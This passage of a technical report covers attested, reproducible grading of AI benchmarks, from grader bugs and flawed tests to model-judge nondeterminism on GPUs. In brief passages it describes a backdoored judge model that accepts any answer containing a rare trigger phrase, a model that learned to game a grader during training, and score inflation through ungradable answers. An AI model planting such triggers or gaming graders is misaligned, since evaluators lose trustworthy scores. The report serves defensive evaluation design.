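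A simpler method is to keep ordinary floating point and return "undecided" for any answer close to the pass/fail cutoff. This prevents an answer from being marked correct on one machine and incorrect on another. But a tiny difference can still change the verdict between "undecided" and correct or incorrect at the boundaries of the "undecided" zone. It works better to have the grader recheck any answer in the zone using fractions or intervals.

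Some graders already have more than two outcomes. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses SymPy to check equations while a language model is still writing its solution. The checker returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and interrupts the model only for "fails". A grading session also needs to distinguish between these cases, because if the log records "incorrect" when SymPy couldn't read an answer in time, that answer can't be told apart from a wrong one.

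The parties have to agree in advance how undecided answers affect the score. They could report a range. In a test of 1,319 questions with 1,159 correct and two undecided, the score would be between 87.87% and 88.02%. Or they could count undecided answers as wrong, which gives a single number. They should not drop undecided answers from the total, because a model could then raise its score by giving an expression too complicated for the grader to decide whenever it didn't know the answer.

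### Time and memory limits

A time limit is more likely than floating-point arithmetic to change a verdict. Symbolic comparison needs a time limit because SymPy would take hours on some expressions. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried several graders for mathematical answers and rejected one partly because it occasionally stalled.

Time limits are usually set in seconds, so a verdict can depend on how busy the machine is. An evaluator who hosts the enclave and wants a low score can give it less processor time, so that the hardest comparisons time out and count as wrong. In some enclaves, the program also gets the time from the host, which could misreport it.

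The solution is to count steps instead of seconds. Python can call a function of the programmer's choice each time it runs a line of code, and that function can stop the comparison after a fixed number of lines:

```
class StepLimit(BaseException): pass

def count(frame, event, arg):
    global steps
    steps += 1
    if steps > 5_000_000: raise StepLimit
    return count

sys.settrace(count)
```

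`StepLimit` extends `BaseException` because libraries often catch ordinary errors and carry on, which would bypass the limit. Counting steps makes the grader several times slower, which is acceptable for a program that usually finishes in milliseconds.

This method counts only lines of Python, and a single line can take almost forever. If a model answers `9**9**9`, Python will try to calculate a number with more than 369 million digits in one step. The grader should check the size of exponents and the length of expressions before it evaluates anything. This includes fractions, since `Fraction("1e999999999")` would try to create a number with a billion digits.

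SymPy's cache can also change the step count. It stores earlier results, so a comparison may take fewer steps if a similar one came before it. Starting a new Python process for each question avoids this. The grader can keep a generous time limit as a safeguard, but if it reaches that limit, it should return "undecided" and log the event.

Memory limits need the same treatment. The grader that He and colleagues use to run model-written programs stops any program that uses more than 50 GB and marks it as failed. On a machine with 32 GB, the operating system would stop the program first, possibly along with the grader. The parties should set a limit well below the memory of any machine they might use, and record when an answer reaches it.

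### Order and random numbers

Python deliberately changes the order of some collections from one run to the next. It stores sets of strings in an order that depends on a hash of each string, and it mixes a random number into that hash every time it starts. This protects web servers from attackers who send thousands of strings chosen to have the same hash. In a grader, it can change a verdict. Suppose the script collects possible final answers from a response in a set and checks only the first:

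```
candidates = {"12", "15"}
answer = next(iter(candidates))
```

`answer` will be "12" in some runs and "15" in others. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to 0 fixes the order of strings in a set. However, Python ignores this setting when started with `-E`, an option a careful reviewer may want because it makes Python ignore variables such as `PYTHONPATH` that could load a different library. The setting also has no effect on objects that Python orders by their location in memory. Using lists, or sorting a set before choosing from it, is safer. The setting is still useful for sets inside libraries, which the parties can't easily rewrite.

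Random test points can also change the verdict. Symbolic algebra can fail to show that two formulas are equal, so many graders, including the one that Elimelech and colleagues follow, insert sample values for the variables and compare the results. For example, √(*x*²) equals *x* when *x* is positive but not when it is negative. If a grader tries three random points, each equally likely to be positive or negative, it will wrongly accept √(*x*²) for *x* one time in eight.

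Fixing the seed, the number that a random generator starts from, makes the test points the same in every run. Each question should have its own seed, made from an agreed value and the question number. With one generator for the whole test, the points for question 40 would depend on how many numbers the first 39 questions had used. The script has to seed SymPy's own random generator separately. A fixed seed also repeats any mistake in every run, so the programmer should deliberately include negative numbers, zero and fractions among the points.

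### Parallel work and parser versions

Graders often check many answers at once to save time. The checks then finish in an unpredictable order, compete for memory, and may share caches or random generators. He et al. first ran their code tests with two parallel-processing methods combined. This system could crash and give incorrect test results, so they switched to a simpler design.

For mathematical answers, the parties can avoid the problem by checking one answer at a time. Elimelech and colleagues' checks took 22 to 25 milliseconds each on average. At that rate, a test with 1,319 questions would take about half a minute, plus the time to start a new process for each question. If a test is too large for this, each question should have its own process with a fixed share of memory, and the grader should sort the results by question number before using them. It should also count correct answers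 as whole numbers, because a total of floating-point scores could depend on the order in which they arrived.

Parser versions can also affect verdicts, although He and colleagues found only trivial differences between versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 of Math-Verify, a popular grading library. The locked package list already prevents this if it includes optional packages. Some libraries use an optional package if it is installed and run different code if it isn't, so two images can behave differently even with the same version of the main library. The images' measurements would also differ, so this is one of the easier problems to find.

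### Testing before the session

The parties can test repeatability by running the finished image many times on public questions, under different conditions. Repeating the same run on the same idle machine would miss most of the problems above.

| What to change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Processor make and model | Libraries that select code to suit the processor |
| `PYTHONHASHSEED` | Verdicts that depend on the order of a set |
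| Order of the questions | Shared caches and random generators |
| Load on the machine | Limits in seconds |
| Available memory | Crashes that count as wrong answers |

Some of these tests need no extra hardware. The tunable that hides processor features can make the GNU C library behave as it would on an older chip. If the image sets `PYTHONHASHSEED` to 0, the testers should override it with different values. If the verdict changes, the script or a library depends on the order of a set.

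The questions should include typical cases and difficult ones, such as answers exactly on the edge of the tolerance and just to either side, equal expressions that are hard for SymPy to compare, enormous powers, broken LaTeX, and responses with two possible final answers. Fallin and Burtscher found a bug in their compression program that affected one integer in about four billion, and a real scientific data set contained that integer.

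After each run, the grader should log its verdict on every question and the number or formula it extracted. The testers can then compare the hashes of the logs. Comparing total scores isn't enough because the total can stay the same when one verdict changes to correct and another to incorrect.

Detecting a random fault by testing takes many runs. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in one run out of a hundred, the chance of missing it in 300 runs is still about 5%. Removing a known cause is therefore much better than testing for its effects.

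Public tests can't include the secret answers, so they may miss a fault that only a secret answer triggers. As a last check, the enclave can grade everything twice during the session, with the questions in a different order the second time. This adds little time when a comparison takes milliseconds. If the two verdicts on a question differ, the grader should record that question as undecided.

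## Does an attested grader grade correctly?

An attested grader doesn't necessarily grade correctly, because the hash ties both parties to the exact code they approved, including any mistakes neither of them noticed. Widely used graders contain many mistakes. The hash also makes them harder to fix, since both parties have to approve the corrected version's new hash.

### Xin's audit of four mathematical graders

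To measure a grader's errors, somebody normally has to decide which of its verdicts are right. In September 2026, Xin avoided this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A grader that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong. Other rewrites deliberately changed the meaning, so a grader that accepts one is also certainly wrong. Xin used 43 kinds of rewriting in all and collected 307,420 verdicts from four grader configurations.

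| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Most common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text-matching grader from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Three-step grader (exact match, numbers, SymPy) | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

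Both configurations of Math-Verify accepted one half written in LaTeX but rejected the same answer when a full stop followed it. The three-step grader, which works like the example grader in this report, returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers but graded the rest correctly.

About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-step grader did slightly better than the text-matching one.

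Xin counted only the kinds of answer that each grader is meant to handle, but the 49.9% disagreement rate between Math-Verify's two configurations is calculated over all 31,266 equivalent pairs. More than a third of those disagreements involve fraction formats that the plain-expression configuration isn't meant to read. It would be unfair to call these bugs, but the model still gets no credit for a correct answer.

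The three-step grader is the one that accepted 10,001 for 10,000, while the other three rejected every answer that was off by one. Because its tolerance is relative, the error it allows keeps growing with the reference answer:

```
Reference     Allowed error     Off by one
    9,999            0.9999     rejected
   10,000            1          accepted
  250,000           25          accepted
```

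A grader with a relative tolerance of 0.01% would accept any number from 249,975 to 250,025 when the reference answer is 250,000. That might be reasonable for a physical measurement, but not for a count of the ways to seat some guests. A tighter tolerance would only raise the size at which wrong whole numbers start to pass, so the grader should compare whole numbers exactly and use a tolerance only when the question asks for a rounded value. Testers could easily miss this flaw because it doesn't appear when every reference answer is below 10,000.

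Math-Verify accepts 79.9% of equivalent answers in one configuration and 53.8% in another, but a hash of Math-Verify alone would be the same for both, so the hash should include the settings. It should also include the code that prepares the reference answers, because He and colleagues found that Math-Verify could alter a reference answer while reading it unless they first wrapped it in LaTeX's `\boxed` command. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and recommends that researchers report the grader's version and extraction settings with their results.

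### How often rule-based graders reject correct answers

Rule-based graders also make mistakes on real responses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical datasets and collected two responses to each question from Qwen and DeepSeek models. GPT-4o labelled each response correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, including some for science questions, and agreed with GPT-4o almost every time (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based graders on the responses from one of the stronger models. The table gives the share of correct answers that each grader accepted.

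| Grader | Easiest maths dataset | Hardest maths dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 47% |

When these graders accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98% of the time. Nearly all their mistakes were rejections of correct answers, such as marking 45° wrong because the reference answer was π/4. A programmer could add a rule for degrees, but there will always be cases nobody thought of. Some of the apparent mistakes may be GPT-4o's, but it agreed with people too often for its errors to explain the results in science.

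The graders also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and give more complicated answers. A grader that worked well on last year's models may therefore be less accurate on a frontier model.

The worst results come from problems that researchers chose partly because their answers are hard to check. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, collected 750 responses to 250 such problems in mathematics. Three rule-based graders accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct ones. The last two figures are for Math-Verify, one for the library and the other for the version in verl, a toolkit for training models. Two parties who agreed to "use Math-Verify" could therefore mean very different graders.

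### Tests that pass wrong programs

In programming tasks, a wrong program passes if none of the hidden tests happens to expose its mistake.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Of its patches (changes to the code), 425 passed the hidden tests. Language models then wrote new tests to look for differences between each passing patch and the developers' own fix. The audit overturned 134 of those passes, nearly a third, which cut the pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. It assumed that the developers' version was right wherever the two differed, so some of the 134 may be acceptable alternatives.

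Better tests let through far fewer wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that, of 216 programs checked after passing their tests but differing from the reference solution, only four (1.85%) were wrong. The tests came from programming contests, where organisers design tests to catch bad solutions.

Tests can also fail correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. Even if none of the other 362 tasks had this problem, it would affect about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some of the tests require details that the task never mentions, while others barely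 check the requested feature.

A grader can also reject a correct program because it expects one particular output. He et al. acknowledge that their system can't handle tasks where an input has several valid outputs.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a proof checker such as Lean can accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem. A model writes a proof in a formal language, and Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step. This confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a wrong translation of the original problem.

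Some of Lean's conventions make this easy to do. Its natural numbers include zero, so a theorem about positive integers needs an extra condition. Subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing any number by zero. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for such problems on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with machine-checked evidence of a fault. The total is not a count of broken problems, because the versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless.

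These faults can move a score in either direction. An AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems because the formal version was weaker than the one he had intended. Nobody noticed the discrepancy until the system found a trivial proof. Other faults make a formal statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 flawed problems of this kind, and neither solved any. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

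The proof checker can have bugs as well. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could report success without a valid proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. If two parties had pinned an older version of Lean by its hash, their grader would still have had the bug.

Formal methods can also check whether a program does what it should, but again somebody has to write a specification of what that is. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for the SWE-bench tasks, only 56% of them passed an audit by other language models. Faulty specifications usually covered only part of the behaviour the task required.

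### Which errors help which side

Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly. If the grader rejects a fraction *r* of its correct answers and accepts a fraction *w* of its incorrect ones, the expected score is:

score = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *w* × (1 − *a*)

On the hardest mathematical dataset in Huang and colleagues' study, Math-Verify rejected 12% of correct answers and verl's grader rejected 22%. If neither accepted any wrong answers, a model that was right 80% of the time would score 70.4% with Math-Verify and 62.4% with verl's grader. The parties can't simply use these error rates to correct the score, because the rates depend on how the model writes its answers.

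A model owner who wants a high score benefits when the grader accepts wrong answers, and an evaluator who wants a low score benefits when it rejects right ones. Their interests switch if the owner is trying to stay below a regulatory threshold. When the purpose is to compare several models, errors matter mainly because they rarely affect every model equally. Hugging Face's old leaderboard grader required each response to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer, but DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box. When Hugging Face replaced the grader, the DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled and the Qwen models' scores more than doubled.

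That seems to have been an honest mistake. But a rival of DeepSeek could have defended the same rule as a reasonable test of following instructions.

Each party also knows something that would help it choose a favourable grader. The model owner can run several graders on its own model's answers to public questions and then argue for the most generous one. The evaluator knows the secret answers, and if many of them are sets, it might prefer the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify, which wrongly rejected 37.5% of Xin's rewritten sets. Neither party would have to tamper with the code, so a reviewer looking for tampering would find nothing.

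The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, since leaked solutions can make rival models look better. This is only speculation, but whoever chooses a grader faces the same temptation, and that choice attracts much less attention.

A model owner who can't influence the choice of grader may still be able to adapt the model to the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned during training to answer in Chinese because the grader wrongly rejected answers in English. The evaluator can reduce this advantage by stating the required format in every question, so that any competent model can follow it.

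### Agreeing on what counts as correct

The parties should write down which answers the grader ought to accept before they argue about its code. Xin found that one configuration of Math-Verify accepted every answer in scientific notation while the other accepted none, and both were working as designed. Without a rule on scientific notation, the parties can't tell whether either result is an error. They also need rules for units, rounding, unreduced fractions and responses that give two answers.

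Both parties should read the code against the grading rules and run it on real responses. Manual checking showed that one popular grader read *a*² as *a*. A reviewer could easily miss that error in the source code, but it is obvious in the output.

The most useful thing they can produce together is a shared set of test pairs, each with the verdict that both parties expect:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Expected verdict | What the pair tests |
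|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2. | Correct | Punctuation |
| {1, 4} | {4, 1} | Correct | Order within a set |
| π/4 | 45° | Correct, if the rules allow degrees | Units |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Incorrect | Tolerance |
| *a*² | *a* | Incorrect | Lost exponents |
| 7 | { | Incorrect | Meaningless symbols |

Xin has published the rewriting code, which could turn a list of public answers into thousands of such pairs without anyone deciding the verdicts. The model owner should add real responses that its model gave to public questions, and people should label them. Each party should also write some pairs independently, because it knows best which errors would hurt it.

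The parties can check whether the set of pairs is good enough by damaging the grader on purpose. They might change the tolerance from `1e-6` to `1e-4`, replace `<=` with `<`, or delete the step that removes spaces, and run all the pairs again. If every verdict stays the same, the set has a gap. Ma and colleagues used this method to test their formal specifications, changing one operator at a time in a correct program and checking that the changed program failed.

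The enclave can catch problems with the secret answers by grading the answer key against itself before it grades the model. Every reference answer should match itself, but Xin cites an earlier finding that one grading program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. The enclave needs to release only the number of failures, which reveals very little about the key.

Attestation won't catch a wrong answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark. The model owner can't check a secret answer key, so it may want an independent reviewer to examine a random sample of the answers.

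### Looking for faults in hidden tests

Programming tasks need a different approach because their grading depends mostly on tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-step method for strengthening these tests. The first step adds tests for code that the existing ones don't reach. The second creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds new tests to reject them.

But new tests can introduce new errors. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, and the improved set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Gupta and Joshi cite a less careful attempt to repair a benchmark, in which 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected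 the reference solution.

For each task, the evaluator should therefore have at least two correct solutions, written independently, and keep a new test only if every solution passes it. The model owner can't see the tests, but it can ask for a signed report of how many wrong programs and how many correct ones the tests rejected.

Formal statements are secret too if they are the test questions. The enclave could run Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic checks on them and release the number of warnings. Those checks can't determine whether a statement expresses the intended problem, so someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics still has to read each statement.

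### When somebody finds a flaw later

Even careful parties will miss some errors in the grader, and by the time an error is found, one party will have a score it likes. They should agree in advance on how to correct the grader.

Only a verdict that breaks the written rules should count as a flaw. Otherwise, a party disappointed with the score could keep proposing "improvements" until it got a better one. The party that finds a flaw should demonstrate it with a public test pair, and the corrected grader should pass that pair and all the earlier ones. Both parties should then rebuild the grader and approve the new hash before either learns how the correction affects the score.

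The new grader should regrade every output, including those nobody has complained about. Each party has a reason to report only the flaws that hurt it, and regrading only selected answers would make this bias worse. When Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's grader, it re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. Their scores rose by an average of 4.66 percentage points.

Regrading is possible only if the outputs and the answer key still exist. The parties can keep both encrypted and release the decryption keys only to an enclave whose measurement they have both approved. They should publish the old and new scores, each with its grader's hash, so readers can see what changed. If they can't agree on a correction, the old score should stand with a description of the alleged flaw.

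Each regrading also reveals a little about the secrets. If the only change is that the new grader accepts percentages, the difference between the two scores shows how many correct answers the model wrote as percentages. The parties can limit this by collecting several corrections and regrading once.

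## Why is a model judge harder to attest than a deterministic grader?

A model judge is a language model that reads a response, usually alongside the reference answer, and writes a verdict. It can grade essays and other free text that the Python grader can't, but it may return different verdicts on the same answer. It can still be attested, because attestation proves a grader's identity, and a judge is identified by files that an enclave can hash: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the prompt, and the inference code, which runs the model. The signed hashes show which judge gave a verdict, even if the same judge would give a different one on another run.

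*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, while an appeals board needs to know that the agency used the ones it declared. The enclave's measurement covers the inference code, weights, rubric and prompt template. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle that includes hashes of the submitted file, the model's full input and its output. Nobody has built the system yet. The design doesn't require the model to give the same proposal the same score twice.

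Disputes are harder to settle when verdicts vary. If a deterministic grader gives a different verdict on a rerun, something is wrong with the program or the machine. A model judge's verdict can change even when nothing is wrong, so a rerun proves much less.

### More files, and much larger ones

An enclave's launch measurement often leaves out the judge model's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual arrangement for running models in enclaves. The enclave image is a general-purpose loader that receives and decrypts the weights after launch, so its measurement is the same whichever judge it loads.

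The loader can hash the weights and record the result, as it would for a script that arrives after launch. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 GB, which takes a little over two minutes to hash at one gigabyte per second.

A model's name doesn't identify its exact weights. Companies often compress weights to fewer bits to save memory, and each compressed version is a different file that may give different verdicts. The parties also have to fix the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token), the length limit, and the code that finds the verdict in the judge's response. In a pilot experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one judge's responses had no readable verdict because they ran past the length limit. Forcing the judge to answer in a fixed format almost eliminated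 the problem.

The inference code is also far larger than SymPy and its two companions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping third-party software in an enclave to a minimum, but a judge typically needs PyTorch or something similar, plus libraries for running it on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA supplies some of those libraries, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, only as compiled files. The parties can agree on the hashes of these files but can't build them from source.

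### Attesting the GPU

A deterministic grader runs on an ordinary processor, inside a single enclave. A large model judge needs one or more GPUs, which are separate devices, so its data has to leave the processor's protected memory.

An enclave can include NVIDIA's recent GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connection to the processor. Multiple GPUs also encrypt the links between them. The verifier checks two signed reports, one from Intel's TDX for the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attaching an ordinary GPU to an enclave, but they warn that this isn't fully secure because data travels to the GPU unencrypted, so two rivals should insist on a GPU with its own attestation.

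*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a working system that runs open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 and attests both the machine and the GPU. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the loss of speed at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The bigger drawback is having to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel, which could be awkward if the model under test were NVIDIA's own.

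### Judges that only their makers can run

Many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers. Customers send text and get back a verdict with the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. Ayyagari's judges all ran on a cloud service like this. The service reported the same version throughout, but Ayyagari points out that a company can change the software behind a model without changing the version. Another model the study had planned to use as a judge disappeared from the service before the study ended, so anyone who had graded a test with it could no longer repeat the grading.

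Using such a service would also send the secret answers and the model's outputs outside the enclave to the company that runs the service, which may be the model owner or a competitor. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of four judges to rank itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on one benchmark. It may have favoured its own answers, or the judges may have differed in how they treated answers that had been cut short.

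A company could solve most of this problem by running its judge in an enclave and letting customers check the attestation. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that does this and publishes its approved model, software and system prompt. Without such a service, the parties need an open-weight judge they can run themselves.

### Weights that nobody can read

Two reviewers can read the Python grader in an afternoon, but nobody can tell what a model judge will do by reading its billions of weights. Suppose the model owner supplies a judge that grades normally but accepts any response containing a certain rare phrase, then trains the model under test to use that phrase. The judge's hash would match, and public tests would almost certainly miss the phrase.

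Planting a backdoor like this may take only a few training examples, according to research cited in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Publishing a model's training data and recipe doesn't rule one out. Rounding differences make every training run come out slightly differently, so an outsider can't confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

Donaghy and colleagues trained a model, Open-1B, to get around this problem. They fixed the order of every calculation, so anyone can repeat any single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute for any one auditor, but many auditors can each check a few steps. This does for weights roughly what a reproducible build does for a program. Auditors can confirm which data went into the model, but not how the model will behave.

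Open-1B has only 1.6 billion weights and trails similar models on benchmarks, partly because its exact arithmetic was slow and limited how much it could be trained. It is probably too weak to judge a frontier model's answers. Weights also have no equivalent of diverse double-compiling, so for now the parties' best protection is to choose an open-weight judge that was released before negotiations began and comes from a company with no stake in the result.

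### Why identical settings give different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time, after scoring every token it could write next. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same input always gives the same text.

In practice, each score comes from long sums, and their rounding depends on the order of the additions. Models usually calculate in BF16, a format that keeps only eight binary digits, compared with 24 in single precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order matters in BF16 but not in single precision:

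```
(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1   gives   1.0078125
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027   gives   1
```

When two tokens have almost the same score, an error of this size can decide which one the model writes. In one run of an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two responses continued from different words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found in four models that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those near 0 or 1. A judge's verdict should therefore be stable when the case is clear, but may change between runs when it is close.

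The order of the additions depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, and the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified batch size as the main reason that online models' outputs vary. A busy server forms larger batches, and the GPU code splits its sums differently for each size. According to the company's post, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, outputs from servers without GPUs vary for the same reason.

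Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across the setups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in single precision. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, more than 90% of the same model's responses diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in single precision. But its accuracy on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of only about one point, so for most problems the diverging responses must have been either all right or all wrong.

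These models were solving problems, but a judge that reasons at length before its verdict probably drifts in the same way. A judge that writes a single word has far fewer chances to drift.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching by having a small model choose 32,640 tokens, first with each text processed alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%), all near-ties. Processing the same texts alone a second time changed none.

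That is encouraging for an enclave that only grades, but processing answers one at a time may not always be enough. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeat runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different text. The paper attributes this to the order of operations on the GPU but doesn't identify the code responsible. One known cause of such differences is *atomic* addition, in which many parts of a GPU add to one total in whatever order they finish.

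### How often verdicts flip

Ayyagari's September 2026 study measured how much verdicts vary. Four judges at temperature zero compared saved answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model, and repeated every comparison ten times. Each run on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, produced 5,000 verdicts.

On average, two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts on 4.94% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. The verdict changed at least once on only 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Across the judges and two benchmarks of this kind, the average disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

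Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall ranking. With the main judge, the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. On the other benchmark, two similar models in the middle of the ranking swapped places in four of the ten runs. With the less stable Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

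Changing the judge had a much larger effect than repeating the run. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, although the truncated answers may explain some of this. Two rivals will therefore probably argue more about which judge to use than about whether its results are stable.

The 4.9% figure doesn't apply directly to an enclave. On a cloud service, other customers' requests can change the batch, and the provider can move work from one type of GPU to another. Ayyagari suspects causes like these but couldn't test for them from outside. An enclave with a known GPU and fixed batches would remove them. The true rates on the cloud service may also be higher than the measured ones, because the service may sometimes have returned a saved verdict instead of rerunning the judge.

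In Ayyagari's tests, the main judge had no firm verdict on about one comparison in eight, and a different GPU or batch size could change the outcome of these close calls. A judge that checks an answer against a reference probably has fewer close calls than one that chooses the better of two essays, but Ayyagari did not test judging with reference answers.

### Making a judge repeatable

The easiest remedy is for the grading program to form the batches itself, from a fixed list of answers in a fixed order. Many inference programs instead group whatever requests have arrived, so a host could change the batches, and with them some close verdicts, by slowing the enclave down. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that keeps the batch's shape and each answer's place in it fixed. An answer's scores are then identical to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch, as long as the software and GPU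 type stay the same.

Recording the conditions also works. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that anyone can reproduce a model's output exactly on NVIDIA hardware, without slowing the original run, if the GPU code avoids atomic additions and somebody records five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how the GPUs divided the work
- the software versions
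- the batch size at every step

An enclave could sign this record along with the verdicts, but a later rerun would still need the same model of GPU.

*Batch-invariant kernels* are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a model using Thinking Machines Lab's version gave identical output 1,000 times in a row but lost about 61.5% of its speed. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% loss of speed in its own test and proposes *verified decoding* instead. The model generates tokens quickly with ordinary routines, a slower deterministic calculation checks them, and the model rewrites from any token that fails. Verified decoding helps most when few requests need to be repeatable, but in a grading session they all do. *Detent* (November 2026) presents batch-invariant kernels that run at nearly normal speed. Even the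 slower kernels would add only minutes or hours to a single test, so two rivals can accept the delay.

Getting the same verdicts on different types of GPU is harder. Single precision makes differences rare but takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which takes 34% less memory than using single precision throughout. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three types of GPU still calculated different scores with LayerCast, although the differences were usually too small to change a token. The paper's method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the sums. It gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model.

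Two other projects go further by reproducing results across different types of hardware. Donaghy and colleagues' library gives bit-for-bit identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, but it trained Open-1B about five times more slowly than standard software would have. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers throughout, and a language model run this way gave the same output hash on ARM and Intel-type processors. If methods like these become fast enough for large models, a regulator could reproduce a judge's verdicts years later on whatever hardware it owns.

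Tests of repeatability need to cover answers of many lengths. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on 512-token texts but changed the scores at more than half of the steps in 256-token texts. Anyone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batch size didn't matter.

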